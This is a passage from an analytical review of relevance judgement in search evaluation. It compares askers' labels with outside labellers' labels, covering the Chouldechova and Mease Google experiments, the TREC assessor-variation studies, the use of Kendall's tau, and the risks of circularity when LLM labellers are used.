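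Labellers who fall back on keywords bias the labels, because they tend to make the same mistakes. They'll accept a page that repeats the words of an error message without explaining it, and reject one that solves the problem in other words. Search systems that rely on matching words would presumably also score better on these labels than they should.

These experts hadn't asked the questions either, so the comparison is closer to silver against bronze than to gold against silver. Askers often have subject expertise too. The Sheffield askers rated their knowledge of their own topics at a median of 6 on a seven-point scale, while the outsiders' median was 1. Wakeling and colleagues found no sign that outsiders who knew more about a topic, or were more interested in it, agreed with the asker more often. That is weak evidence against Kinney and colleagues, because few outsiders claimed any knowledge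 of the topics, which left little variation to study. General web pages may also require less expertise to judge than biomedical ones.

Skill at judging for other people may matter separately from knowledge of the subject. Janes (1994), in *Other people's judgments*, found that the more library training and experience students and librarians had, the closer they came to real users' own labels when rejudging documents for them. Much of a librarian's work is finding out what someone else is looking for, which a typical outside labeller has never practised.

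People who know less about a subject also seem easier to talk out of their judgements. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* describes a small 2026 test in which experts reviewed their disagreements with a language model about a long research report. They could keep their own judgement or switch to the model's, and they switched more often when the topic was further from their expertise. They may have been right to switch, since the model's explanations sometimes clarified whether a detail mattered. But if outside labellers see a model's judgement before giving their own, those who know the least will probably add the least independent information.

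### How strict to be

Two judges can agree about what a document offers but disagree about whether that is enough to make it relevant. In Janes and McKinney (1992), *Relevance judgements of actual users and secondary judges*, undergraduates and graduate students in library studies judged records that real users had already judged for their own searches. The students did reasonably well, but they had a higher threshold for calling a record relevant and used the parts of each record differently from the users.

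Saracevic reports that non-experts tend to be more generous than experts. In Sheffield, participants accepted almost the same share of pages for their own searches (44.8 per cent) as for other people's (44.7 per cent). It would therefore be unwise to adjust outsiders' labels on the assumption that outsiders are always too strict or always too generous.

A difference in strictness does less damage than a misunderstanding. A labeller who is consistently stricter than the asker may still rank the documents in the same order, which a graded scale would preserve, but one who has assumed the wrong meaning of "dog day afternoon" will get the order wrong too. With yes-or-no labels, both problems appear only as disagreement with the asker.

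### Listening to outside labellers think

Most of these studies compare finished labels and infer why they disagree. Al Harbi (2016), in *Studying Relevance Judging Behavior of Secondary Assessors*, asked outside labellers to think aloud as they judged. The thesis includes work first published with Mark Smucker in 2014. Nine graduate students each judged 36 news stories for four TREC topics, and Al Harbi compared their 324 judgements with those of NIST's assessors.

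In their comments, the students sounded certain about 196 judgements, moderately certain about 100 and close to guessing on 25. Al Harbi could not classify the other three. One student, looking for stories that named drugs for mental illness, found a mention of Ritalin and attention deficit disorder, wondered whether the disorder was a mental illness, and concluded, "I'm not sure." The form accepted only "relevant" or "not relevant", so the label did not record this doubt.

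The students disagreed with NIST on 83 of the 324 judgements. The reasons for these disagreements are more informative than the rate, which is probably higher than usual because Al Harbi chose a third of the stories from those that earlier labellers had disagreed on.

| Al Harbi's explanation | Student accepted, NIST rejected | Student rejected, NIST accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student missed the relevant part of the story | 0 | 44 | 44 |
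| Student had trouble applying the topic | 24 | 3 | 27 |
| Student lacked knowledge or concentration | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| NIST's assessor made a mistake | 5 | 0 | 5 |

More than half of the disagreements arose because a student failed to find relevant material that was in the story. Rushing was apparently not the cause, since on relevant stories that most earlier labellers had accepted, students who wrongly rejected the story spent an average of 97 seconds on it, and those who accepted it spent 56. An asker presumably knows better what to look for, and several Sheffield participants mentioned that choosing which words to scan for was harder when the search was someone else's.

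Judging for somebody else also generally takes more work. Participants in Sheffield spent an average of 68 milliseconds per word on other people's searches and 53 on their own, and went back to the description more than three times as often. They were also less interested, and one said it was "hard to care" whether a document was relevant. Errors from fatigue or boredom are mostly random, so extra labels should help with them. But if the relevant sentence is at the bottom of a long document, many labellers will miss it, and the majority label will be wrong too.

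Al Harbi's categories depend on one researcher's interpretation of what the students said. The reference labels also have a weakness, because some of the stories are newer than the topics and the NIST assessor who judged them may not have written the topic. The five disagreements that Al Harbi blames on NIST all concern one story. It named Prozac and Zoloft as treatments for depression, but the assessor rejected it for the topic on drugs for mental illness.

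Labellers' ratings of their own certainty don't reliably show which judgements need extra opinions. In a second experiment, Al Harbi found that judgements made with high certainty agreed with NIST more often, but only on the easier documents. On documents that had divided earlier labellers, accuracy was low however certain the labeller felt. The film example suggests a reason, since someone who has never come across the phrase "dog day afternoon" will be quite sure that the query is about the film. In Sheffield, over half of the participants used the confidence scale to record how relevant a page was, which makes such ratings even harder to use.

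### What a written narrative can remove

*NormasTCU* (2026) introduces a Brazilian Portuguese collection in which four people judged 812 query-document pairs on a three-level scale, with no statement of the intent behind the query. For 18 per cent of the pairs, at least one person chose the lowest level and another chose the highest. For a further 28 per cent, the judgements differed by one level. Nobody judged the same pairs with a statement of intent, so it's unclear how much of this disagreement such a statement would have prevented.

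A narrative changes the ceiling by changing p from the share of everyone with the query who would accept the page to the share of people with both that query and that narrative who would. If the asker writes "I have just seen the film and didn't understand the title", p for a page explaining the film's title rises from 0.6 to nearly 1, and so does the ceiling. A narrative can therefore resolve almost all ambiguity in the query's meaning, and it can make the asker's purpose clear if they think to state it. It can also settle in advance some questions about how strictly to judge, as the AMTRAK narrative did by allowing comparisons with bus subsidies.

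A narrative helps much less with the other causes. An asker could list everything they have already read, but few would. They could define a technical term, but they couldn't teach a labeller enough biomedicine to follow a paper. Al Harbi had to leave three people out of the analysis. They had asked the researcher for help with a topic about radio waves and brain cancer, whose narrative mentioned car phones, which they had never heard of.

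A long narrative also gives the labeller more to remember. Al Harbi's four topics suggest that this could be a serious problem:

| Topic | Length in words | Non-relevant stories wrongly accepted | Relevant stories missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio waves and brain cancer | 117 | 0% | 44% |
| Black bear attacks | 93 | 6% | 53% |
| Railway accidents | 58 | 37% | 3% |
| Mental illness drugs | 33 | 24% | 8% |

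With the longer descriptions, students accepted few bad stories but missed about half of the good ones. The bear topic covered the frequency and causes of attacks and the steps wildlife officials had taken to control the animals. One student rejected a story about a bear attacking a boy at a scout camp because it described "just one incident". The story also included the officials' response, which the student had forgotten to look for. The person who wrote the narrative would have been less likely to forget it.

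Four topics are too few to separate the effect of length from that of subject matter, and bear attacks may simply be harder to judge than railway accidents. Wakeling and colleagues found no link between the length of a description and the number of pages that people accepted, but most of their descriptions were similar in length. Parry and colleagues gave judges fixed narratives for only three queries, and their figures mainly compare difficult queries with easier ones. Al Harbi reports that Kinney and colleagues recommended giving generalists a clear and concise statement of intent. That seems a reasonable compromise, since a single sentence can distinguish the film from the phrase.

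If the asker is unavailable, someone else has to write the narrative. In *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments*, Keller, Fröbe and colleagues report that LLM labellers that saw only the query accepted many more documents and agreed less. Narratives written by language models brought their labels closer to those of human assessors, even when the narratives weren't very similar to human-written ones.

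Some of those narratives drew on documents that human assessors had already judged, so they could convey something about what the assessors wanted. A narrative that a model writes from the query alone contains no new information about the asker. It can make labellers more consistent and less generous, but it can't raise the limit on how often they can agree with askers. If it described the film, every labeller who followed it would agree with 60 per cent of askers, and if it described the phrase, with 40 per cent.

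## Testing whether askers pick the better results

The Sheffield agreement rates, like the ceilings in the film example, are based on the assumption that the asker's label is correct, so they can't show whether the asker or an outside labeller judges better.

### Askers marked against their own labels

In the AMTRAK example, the outside labeller has a recall of 0.75 and a precision of 0.6 when scored against the asker's labels. When the asker is scored against the outside labeller's labels, the asker has a recall of 0.6 and a precision of 0.75. The documents and labels are the same in both cases, and each judge looks imperfect simply because the other's labels are used as the answer key.

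Soboroff (2024), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, argues that no system can beat the answer key it is scored against, because a ranking gets the highest possible score when it puts every document the key calls relevant ahead of all the others. A system that finds a good document the key has wrongly rejected loses marks for it. A second assessor scored against the first assessor's labels also loses marks for disagreeing, even if the second assessor is right.

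*LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) illustrates how much a circular test can inflate scores. In one experiment, an LLM labeller called UMBRELA re-ranked the results of existing search systems, then supplied the labels for scoring the new rankings. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 on nDCG, where 1 is perfect, but between 0.68 and 0.72 when scored on human labels. Scoring askers against their own labels is even more circular, because they would always get a perfect score.

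Merging several people's labels into one "gold" label doesn't solve the problem either. Developers often check LLM labellers by measuring how well they agree with this merged label. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) argues that many items may have no gold label, because the item is ambiguous or people disagree about it for good reasons. The person who typed "dog day afternoon meaning" can say which meaning they had in mind, but could still misjudge a page.

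Standardised exams, which Soboroff mentions, avoid the problem. A language model can do better than most people in such an exam, and we can measure this because the people who sit it didn't write the answers. A fair comparison of askers and outside labellers likewise needs right answers that come from neither group.

### A contest with a known better side

Chouldechova and Mease, then at Stanford and Google, deliberately made one set of search results worse than another so that they would know which was better. They first needed queries whose askers they could reach. Over 19 weeks, they wrote seven times to a large pool of paid assessors in the United States, and each time an assessor could contribute one query. The assessors picked queries from their own Google search histories that they had made for personal reasons, not for an earlier rating job. This produced 23,530 queries, including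 some duplicates.

The researchers ran six experiments over the next seven weeks. Judges saw a query with two lists of ten results side by side and chose the list they would "prefer if you were the user issuing the query", or said they had no preference. The researchers randomised which list went on the left and marked any result that appeared in both. Each query went to its asker and to five other people from the pool, so an experiment with 5,000 queries involved 30,000 tasks. The screen did not show judges which queries were their own.

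The outside labellers had also contributed queries. An assessor could be the asker for one query and an outsider for the next, so a general difference in skill or training between the two groups can't explain the results. This makes the comparison cleaner than the one Bailey and colleagues made between gold and bronze judges. It still doesn't separate the effect of having asked from the effect of knowing the subject, because people probably know more than a stranger does about the things they search for.

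To make one list better, Chouldechova and Mease relied on the principle that Google's own order is, on average, better than any rearrangement of it. They used this principle in several ways:

| Experiment | Better list | Worse list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google's result 1, then results 12 to 20 | Result 1, then results 42 to 50 |
| 2 | Results 1 to 10 | The same ten, with two from places 2 to 5 and two from places 6 to 10 swapped |
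| 3 | Results 1 to 10 | Results 11 and 12 inserted in second and third place, pushing out 9 and 10 |
| 4 | Result 1, then results 12 to 20 | The same, with result 21 inserted in fifth place, pushing out 20 |
| 5 | Results 1 to 10 for the full query | Results 1 to 10 for the query without its third word |

The first four experiments used the same random sample of 5,000 queries. Experiment 5 used all 4,870 queries of five words or more. In one example, the worse list for "Chase Freedom Mastercard double warranty" came from a search that left out "Mastercard".

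Experiment 6 tested a real change that Google was considering, on the 4,420 queries it affected. Nobody knew which list was better, so the experiment could show that askers and outsiders had different preferences, but not which group was more accurate.

### A small but mostly significant advantage

A judge scored 1 for choosing the better list, 0 for no preference and −1 for choosing the worse list. The mean score is therefore the share of right choices minus the share of wrong ones. For each query, Chouldechova and Mease subtracted the outsiders' average score from the asker's. They called the mean difference significant if its 95 per cent confidence interval did not include zero.

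Askers had the higher mean score in all five experiments with a known better list. The difference was significant in experiments 1, 2 and 5, but not in 3 and 4. The two groups also differed significantly in experiment 6, which had no known better list. The first four experiments shared their queries and drew on the same pool of people, so their results are not fully independent.

The gaps were small, ranging from 0.003 to 0.049 in the first five experiments. A gap of 0.049 would arise if about five more people in every hundred chose the better list instead of having no preference. The outsiders also preferred the better list in all five experiments, by a margin unlikely to be due to chance. With this many judgements, a search company would have identified the better list in all five pairs from the outsiders' judgements alone.

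The askers' advantage took different forms in different experiments. In experiment 1, they chose the worse list about as often as outsiders did but were less likely to have no preference. In experiment 5, they chose the worse list less often than outsiders did but were about as likely to have no preference. One possible reason is that an asker knows whether the missing third word mattered, while an outsider may be satisfied with results that ignore it.

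Experiment 4 unsurprisingly found no clear advantage for askers. Its two lists shared nine of their ten results, and the two that differed were neighbours in Google's ranking, so an asker's knowledge could help little in choosing between them. Experiment 3 is harder to explain, because both groups could tell those lists apart fairly easily and the askers still did no better. Marking the shared results may have helped the outsiders by directing them to the few pages that differed.

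### How many judgements an asker saves

Even a slightly higher mean score can be useful, because it lets researchers reach a verdict with fewer judgements. Suppose that $n$ people each judge one query, and that their scores have a mean of $m$ and a standard deviation of $s$, which measures how widely the scores spread. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the true mean is

$$m \pm 1.96\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

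The result is significantly positive if the lower end of this interval is above zero, which means that $m > 1.96\,s/\sqrt{n}$. Rearranging gives the number of judgements required:

$$n > \left(\frac{1.96\,s}{m}\right)^2$$

If 50 of every 100 outsiders choose the better list (scored 1), 30 have no preference (0) and 20 choose the worse one (−1), the mean score is 0.30, the standard deviation is 0.781, and a significant result takes 27 judgements. If askers give five more right answers and five fewer "no preference" answers, the mean rises to 0.35 and 20 judgements are enough. If they give five fewer wrong answers and five more "no preference" answers, the mean is also 0.35, but the scores are less spread out, so 17 judgements are enough.

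Chouldechova and Mease worked out the required numbers for their own data, after cutting it down to one asker and one outsider per query:

| Experiment | Askers needed | Outside labellers needed | Saving from using askers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 24 | 21% |
| 2 | 191 | 322 | 41% |
| 3 | 60 | 60 | 0% |
| 4 | 1,381 | 1,545 | 11% |
| 5 | 24 | 43 | 44% |

Dividing the third column by the second shows roughly how many outside judgements one asker's judgement was worth. The figure was about 1.8 in experiment 5, 1.7 in experiment 2 and only 1 in experiment 3. If askers cost twice as much per judgement as outsiders, they would have been worse value in all five experiments.

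These sample sizes are too low for planning a new experiment, because the formula doesn't account for statistical power (the chance of detecting a real difference). A new sample's mean is about as likely to fall below the true mean as above it, so an experiment with exactly the minimum number of judges would miss significance about half the time. Replacing 1.96 with about 2.80 in the formula raises the chance of reaching significance to four in five, but roughly doubles the sample. Experiment 2 would then need about 390 askers or 660 outsiders, so using askers would still reduce the number of judges by the same percentage.

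The formula also shows when askers should be most useful. If their mean is higher than the outsiders' by a fixed amount $\Delta$ and the scores are equally spread out, then

$$\frac{\text{askers needed}}{\text{outsiders needed}} = \left(\frac{m}{m+\Delta}\right)^2$$

where $m$ is now the outsiders' mean. Take a $\Delta$ of 0.04, which is close to the gaps in experiments 1 and 5, and a standard deviation of 0.8:

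| Outsiders' mean score | Outsiders needed | Askers needed | Judgements saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 (systems very close) | 1,537 | 385 | 1,152 |
| 0.10 | 246 | 126 | 120 |
| 0.36 (one system clearly better) | 19 | 16 | 3 |

Adding 0.04 to a mean of 0.04 doubles it and so cuts the required sample by three quarters, but adding 0.04 to a mean of 0.36 makes little difference. Search companies mostly test small changes to systems that already work well, so the first row may be the most relevant to them.

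However, $\Delta$ may shrink as the systems get closer, because knowing what the query meant can't help much when two lists are nearly identical. The lists in experiment 4 were the hardest to tell apart, and using askers there cut the sample by only 11 per cent, based on a difference that was not significant. Experiment 2 is more encouraging, since its lists were also fairly close and askers still cut the sample by 41 per cent.

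### Google's ranking as the standard

This test rates judges higher when they agree with Google, which could introduce a new circularity. In a submission published on a British government website, Google explains that its guidelines for raters define the standard of relevance it uses to test changes to its results, and that it designs its algorithms to return results that meet this standard. The submission mentions a September 2025 version of the guidelines, but if Google worked in a similar way when Chouldechova and Mease ran their experiments, outside labellers had helped to shape the ranking. That should have favoured the outside labellers, which makes the askers' advantage more impressive.

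Askers probably had some influence on Google's ranking too. As Soboroff notes, search systems use patterns of clicks to rank results, and the people who click are askers. The ranking was therefore probably not fully independent of either askers or labellers.

How much this matters depends on the experiment. Experiment 1 requires only that results 12 to 20 are usually better than results 42 to 50, which few people would dispute. Experiment 2 relies on the stronger assumption that Google put its top ten in a good order. Experiment 5 depends mainly on the full query being a better description of what the asker wanted than the shortened one.

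A list that is better on average may still be worse for a particular asker. If most people who type "dog day afternoon meaning" want the film, Google will presumably rank pages about the film first. An outsider who assumes the asker wants the film will then tend to choose the "better" list. An asker who wants the phrase may have good reason to choose the other list, and would lose a point for doing so. The scoring penalises askers for using some of the private knowledge that makes their labels valuable, so the experiments may understate their advantage.

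For the same reason, we can't tell from the experiments whether any individual label was right. The experiments show that askers as a group lean slightly more towards lists that are better for most people. When a single asker prefers the worse list, they may have made a mistake or had an unusual need.

### Memory, chosen queries and missing answers

The askers had already run their queries on Google. In experiments 2, 3 and 5, the better list was Google's current top ten, so some askers may have chosen it because it resembled the results they had seen before. Chouldechova and Mease designed experiment 1 to rule this out by replacing results 2 to 10 in both lists with results from much further down, which most askers had probably never seen.

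The askers' advantage in experiment 1 was still significant, so memory of the earlier results can't fully explain it. But the saving was 21 per cent, about half that in experiments 2 and 5, where familiarity could have helped. Familiarity should also have helped in experiment 3, but the saving there was zero, which is evidence against a strong effect of memory. The 21 per cent is probably the safest estimate of what askers gain from understanding their own queries, although it comes from one experiment with one kind of difference between the lists.

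Forgetting could have had the opposite effect. Up to about six months could pass between contributing a query and judging it, and the screen didn't show who had asked. An asker who had forgotten the search was in much the same position as an outside labeller.

The choice of queries may also have affected the result. The assessors knew that other people would see the queries they contributed, and the instructions discouraged anything highly personal or confidential. They may have chosen queries that a stranger would understand, which would have reduced the askers' advantage, or ones they remembered well, which would have increased it. The contributed queries had about half the rate of spelling errors found in a random sample of Google's US queries. Chouldechova and Mease suggest that assessors who had misspelled a query and then corrected it contributed the corrected version.

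Many judgements were also missing. The analysis could only use the 39 to 55 per cent of queries, depending on the experiment, for which the asker and at least one outsider had responded. Both groups judged the same queries, so an unusually easy set wouldn't favour either group. But people may have been more likely to skip their own queries when they had forgotten what they wanted, which would leave the better-informed askers in the data.

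### The change that Google did not disclose

Of the six experiments, only Experiment 6 offers a comparison with people's behaviour in real searches. Google's earlier human assessors had been fairly negative about the change, while measurements from live traffic were much closer to neutral. In the new experiment, outsiders were again negative and askers were roughly neutral. The experimenters took this as a sign that askers represented real users better than outsiders did.

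If that is right, the outsiders' error would be a bias that no majority vote can remove, which is a more serious problem than needing a larger sample. More outside labels would have made Google more certain that users disliked the change, when users were more or less indifferent.

But the evidence for this is thin. Chouldechova and Mease do not describe the change or publish the traffic data, and they admit that their argument isn't convincing without those details. Google was interested in this change because its usual evaluation methods had given conflicting results, though they had agreed on most other changes. The example may therefore show what can happen in an exceptional case but reveal little about how often outside labellers mislead a search company.

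### The difficulty of recruiting askers

Chouldechova and Mease give three practical reasons why it will be hard to use askers in most evaluations. A company can't pick queries from its logs and then track down the people who typed them, so it has to recruit people first and ask them for queries. Some of those people will later drop out, leaving queries without an asker to judge the results. It is also hard to make sure that the volunteered queries are typical of what the public searches for. Chouldechova and Mease do not claim to have a good method for finding suitable askers.

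An alternative is to have people compare results while they are searching. Thomas and Hawking (2008), in *Experiences evaluating personal metasearch*, gave volunteers a tool that searched all of a person's usual online sources at once and included a side-by-side comparison. Someone who compares results during a search doesn't need to recall an old query or choose one that looks respectable. Outsiders would have trouble judging the same results, however, because the results may come from private sources. Bing has since collected some labels from real searchers, but most evaluations still don't use such labels.

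Researchers who can't get askers to judge results sometimes cite Chouldechova and Mease to caution readers about their own labels. *Relevance Assessments for Web Search Evaluation* (2022) describes a collection of 32,375 topic-document pairs labelled by 24 students, all of them bronze judges. Leaving out any one student's labels barely changed the agreement among the rest, which stayed between 0.417 and 0.432 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for more than two judges. This suggests the students were about equally reliable, but the paper acknowledges that askers might have given more reliable labels.

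The warning is reasonable, but Chouldechova and Mease's figures don't apply directly because their judges chose between two lists of ten results, while the students graded one page at a time. Choosing between lists is closer to giving a preference label. An asker's knowledge could matter more or less when there is nothing to compare a page with.

Chouldechova and Mease also expected askers to become necessary because search engines increasingly adapt results to a person's location, past queries and social connections. An outsider has little basis for judging results chosen for somebody else, so the researchers thought outside labels might become completely useless for many experiments with personalised results. Their experiments could not test this prediction because every judge saw the same unpersonalised results.

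## When different judges change which system wins

A search company comparing versions of its engine, or a researcher comparing new methods on an old test collection, can tolerate many wrong labels as long as the better system still scores higher. Outside labellers may therefore be good enough for ranking systems even if they often disagree with askers about individual documents.

### How disagreements cancel out

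In the AMTRAK example, changing the judge turned a lead of 0.25 for system A into a lead of 0.25 for system B. On another topic, the outside labeller's mistakes might favour A. Researchers rank systems by their average score over many topics, often about 50, so these gains and losses partly cancel out. If the outside labeller is stricter than the asker but lowers every system's score by the same amount, the order stays the same.

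Suppose that A beats B by an average of $g$ on a set of $n$ topics when askers supply the labels. Replacing the asker with an outside labeller changes A's lead on each topic by a random amount, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $s$. If these changes are independent and roughly normal, the chance that the outsiders' labels put B ahead is

$$P(\text{reversal}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{g\sqrt{n}}{s}\right)$$

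where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. With 50 topics and an $s$ of 0.10, the average lead has a standard deviation of about 0.014. Outsiders would then reverse a true gap of 0.03 about 2 per cent of the time and a gap of 0.01 about 24 per cent of the time.

Now suppose that the outsiders share a bias that costs A an average of 0.02 per topic. For example, the outsiders might fall back on keywords, which A relies on less than B does. The gap in the formula shrinks from $g$ to $g - 0.02$:

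| Topics | Gap 0.03, no bias | Gap 0.01, no bias | Gap 0.03, bias 0.02 | Gap 0.01, bias 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2% | 24% | 24% | 76% |
| 200 | under 0.01% | 8% | 8% | 92% |
| 1,000 | under 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

In the second-to-last column, the gap is larger than the bias and extra topics still help. In the last column the bias is larger, so the labels favour the worse system and extra topics only make the wrong result look more certain.

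The values of 0.10 and 0.02 are invented. The real $s$ should be smaller for two systems that return mostly the same documents, because a changed label then affects both. The formula also treats the topics as fixed, although a different set of topics could change which system wins, regardless of who judged them.

### Early tests with a handful of methods

In 1968, Lesk and Salton had eight people judge search results for the SMART system. Together they judged results for 48 queries of their own, and each also judged results for six queries that somebody else had posed. According to Saracevic, the askers' and outsiders' judgements agreed only 30 per cent of the time. Lesk and Salton then scored three search techniques using four sets of labels: the askers', the outsiders', only the documents that both accepted, and all the documents that either accepted. The three techniques ranked in the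 same order with all four sets.

However, three techniques make only three pairs, and if the gaps between them were wide, even poor labels would have preserved the order. Cleverdon's test at Cranfield was more demanding because it ranked 19 indexing languages, which make 171 pairs. In 1970 he reported that the rankings from three specialists' labels correlated with the original ranking at 0.92, 0.92 and 0.94. In 1979 Kazhdan compared one expert's labels with those of a group of 30 experts on 60 queries in electrical engineering. Seven ways of representing the documents kept the same order with both sets of labels, with one exception.

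Burgin (1992) used the cystic fibrosis collection, whose four sets of judgements included one from the query's author. Averaged over all 100 queries, the performance of six ways of representing documents hardly depended on whose labels he used, but he found many noticeable differences on individual queries. Both results are expected from the averaging argument. With a single topic and an $s$ of 0.10, outsiders' labels would reverse even a gap of 0.03 about 38 per cent of the time.

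### Changing the judge at TREC

*Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (Voorhees, 2000) repeated the experiment on a much larger scale. At TREC-4, the person who wrote each topic judged the pool as usual. Two other assessors then judged up to 200 of the documents that the topic's writer had accepted and up to 200 that the writer had rejected. Fourteen people took part, according to NIST's slide about the study, *Experiment 1*. Voorhees dropped one topic because one of the two other assessors had found nothing relevant, which left 48.

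The author's overlap with the other two assessors averaged 0.42 for one and 0.49 for the other. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* (2012), which reanalyses the same data, explains why these figures are too high for the whole pool. The other assessors saw about 91 per cent of the documents the author had accepted but only 14 per cent of those the author had rejected, so they had few chances to accept a document the author had rejected. Extrapolating to the whole pool reduces the figures to about 0.30 and 0.35.

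Voorhees then ranked 33 systems by mean average precision, using different combinations of judges. Each of the 48 topics had three judges, which gives 3<sup>48</sup> ways to choose one judge per topic, so she could try only a sample. The mean tau between the resulting rankings was 0.938, according to another NIST slide, *Consistency*. On average, then, two rankings ordered about 3 per cent of the system pairs differently, or 16 of the 528. Two random combinations will use the same judge for about a third of the topics, so changing the judge on every topic would probably have reversed somewhat more pairs.

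All of these judges were NIST assessors, so this is a fairly good test of whether it matters who wrote the topic, although the topic writers may also have known more about their subjects. The share of reversed pairs is close to what Bailey and colleagues found when they replaced gold judges with silver ones.

In a second test, Voorhees used labels that a University of Waterloo group had made for the 50 topics of TREC-6. The group had judged more than 13,000 documents while preparing its own entry. Overlap with the official labels was only 0.33, but the ranking of 74 systems was again fairly stable. The Waterloo judges had a different background and way of working from NIST's assessors, so similar training can't fully explain the stable rankings.

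NIST also checked whether combining several judges' opinions would change the ranking of systems in a question-answering evaluation. NIST's *Judgment Sets ("Qrels")* describes sets that used one of three judges' judgements for each of 198 questions, and an adjudicated set in which the disagreements had been settled. NIST's *Compute Correlation among Rankings* reports a mean tau of 0.963 between the rankings from different single-judge sets, and 0.956 between those rankings and the one from the adjudicated set. Settling the disagreements therefore changed the ranking about as much as swapping one judge for another. If the goal is to rank systems, the money for second and third opinions might be better spent on more topics.

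These results apply only to comparisons between systems. Voorhees warns in *Philosophy of IR Evaluation* that a system's absolute score changes when the assessor changes. A company therefore can't use outside labels to conclude that 70 per cent of its results satisfy askers, even if the same labels correctly show which of its engines is better.

### Tau of 0.9 as a pass mark

Voorhees observed that system rankings based on different human judges usually have a tau above 0.9, and this figure has become a standard for deciding when human judges can be replaced. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) compares system rankings from an LLM labeller's judgements with rankings from reference labels on two collections. The paper treats the rankings as equivalent because the taus, which were between 0.90 and 0.93, reached 0.9.

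A tau of 0.9 means that one pair of systems in 20 is in the opposite order, and the top two systems may be one of those pairs. *A New Rank Correlation Coefficient for Information Retrieval*, by Yilmaz, Aslam and Robertson, criticises tau on this point because retrieval researchers often care most about the top of a ranking. Reversed pairs do little harm if they are scattered among systems of nearly equal quality. If they all involve one type of system, the substitute judge is probably biased for or against it, and that bias matters even when tau is 0.9.

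### Errors that favour some systems

*Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* includes a simulation in which larger labelling errors did less harm to the ranking of systems. The researchers started with the TREC-4 authors' labels and randomly changed some to imitate a second assessor. In one version, the chance of a change depended only on whether the author had accepted or rejected the document. In the other, it also depended on how highly the 33 systems had ranked the document. The researchers generated 1,000 sets of labels with each version and compared them with a real second assessor's labels.

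| Chance of changing a label | Typical error in a system's score | Mean tau with the real second assessor's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the systems' rankings | 0.114 | 0.919 |
| Depends on the systems' rankings | 0.015 | 0.867 |

The first version cut the systems' scores to half or less of what they should have been, but it cut them all by similar amounts and so mostly kept their order. The second gave nearly correct scores but put the systems in the wrong order more often. It tended to favour documents that many systems had ranked highly, so it favoured systems that resembled the majority and would have underrated one that found good documents by an unusual method.

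The direction of the errors also matters. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* cites a simulation by Carterette and Soboroff in which strict judges kept the ranking stable and generous judges disrupted it. One likely reason is that pools contain many more irrelevant documents than relevant ones. The average TREC-3 pool had 196 relevant documents and 1,750 others. With a 5 per cent error rate, a strict judge would wrongly reject about 10 relevant documents, while a generous judge would wrongly accept about 88 irrelevant ones. If non-experts are more generous than experts, as Saracevic suspects, this could help explain why bronze judges changed the ranking at CSIRO when silver judges barely did.

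Systems that depend on a person's decisions are also more affected by a change of judge. In an evaluation of searches for legal evidence, where people were heavily involved in the searching, correcting the assessors' errors changed the relative scores considerably. A team that interprets a request as the judge does will do well, but may do badly under a judge who interprets it differently.

The order in which judges read the documents can favour some systems. The students who labelled the web collection in *Relevance Assessments for Web Search Evaluation* produced eight sets of labels, four with the pooled documents in random order and four with the more promising documents first. The rankings of systems were generally similar, but the lowest tau between two sets was 0.733, so about 13 per cent of pairs of systems changed places. On average, rankings agreed least when the two sets came from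 different reading orders, so the students' errors were apparently not independent.

### Too few topics

Wallis and Thom (1996) reported the best-known exception to the early run of stable results. They compared two search techniques on seven computer science queries and judged 80 documents for each query themselves. Their agreement with the original labels on relevant documents was 48 per cent, higher than the 30 per cent in Lesk and Salton's experiment. Even so, which technique did better depended on whose labels they used.

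The two techniques had similar scores under every set of labels, so the reversal isn't surprising. With seven topics and an $s$ of 0.10, a change of judge would reverse a gap of 0.01 about 40 per cent of the time and a gap of 0.03 about 21 per cent. The experiment is weak evidence that outside labels are biased, but it does give a good reason not to pick a winner from seven topics.

Organisers of modern evaluations often have the same problem because second judgements are expensive. *Overview of the TREC 2022 NeuCLIR Track* (2023) describes a test of search across languages in which second assessors rejudged 28 combinations of topic and language. For Chinese documents, tau was between 0.83 and 0.88. The lowest values across the languages were just above 0.62 for measures such as nDCG and just above 0.50 for recall. At a tau of 0.50, a quarter of the pairs of systems are in opposite orders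 under the two sets of judgements.

The overview concludes that the order of systems "may not change much" with a different assessor, though it notes that chance has more effect with so few topics. This seems too optimistic for the recall results. A larger test might well produce higher taus, but anyone choosing a system from these topics would have had to rely on the less stable ranking.

### A different standard on every topic

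Judging more or less strictly can also change which system wins, even with many topics. At TREC-9, assessors labelled web pages as not relevant, relevant or highly relevant, and chose the best page for each of 50 topics. The three assessors agreed on the best page only 34 per cent of the time. In *Evaluation by Highly Relevant Documents* (2001), Voorhees used these labels to test the effect of counting only the highly relevant pages. Saracevic reports that the systems best at finding highly relevant pages were not the same as those best at finding relevant pages in general.

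This result is compatible with Voorhees's earlier finding that rankings are stable, although Saracevic thinks the two contradict each other. In the earlier test, the judges' disagreements could favour one system on one topic and its rival on the next. Raising the standard changes the labels in the same direction on every topic and benefits some systems more than others, so averaging over topics can't remove the effect.

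An asker who needs one page that solves a problem may have a much higher standard than an outsider who accepts anything on the subject. If that difference is consistent across queries, the two judges could prefer different search engines no matter how many queries they judge. But if the asker's higher standard lowers every engine's score by a similar amount, the choice of judge won't change which engine wins.

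### Rejudging a modern collection

Most of the early collections had detailed topics, yes-or-no labels and much simpler search systems than today's. Parry and colleagues tested whether rankings were still stable under newer conditions by rejudging 43 topics from TREC's 2019 Deep Learning track. Its documents are short passages, its labels have four grades, and its topics are bare queries with no narrative.

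Eight retrieval researchers did the judging, two for each topic. They saw every passage that the original NIST assessor had placed above the lowest grade, plus a sample of the rejected ones. The queries came from Bing's search logs, so neither the new judges nor the NIST assessors had asked them. The experiment tests replacing one outside labeller with another, so it can't show whether either labeller's judgements rank the systems as the askers' judgements would have.

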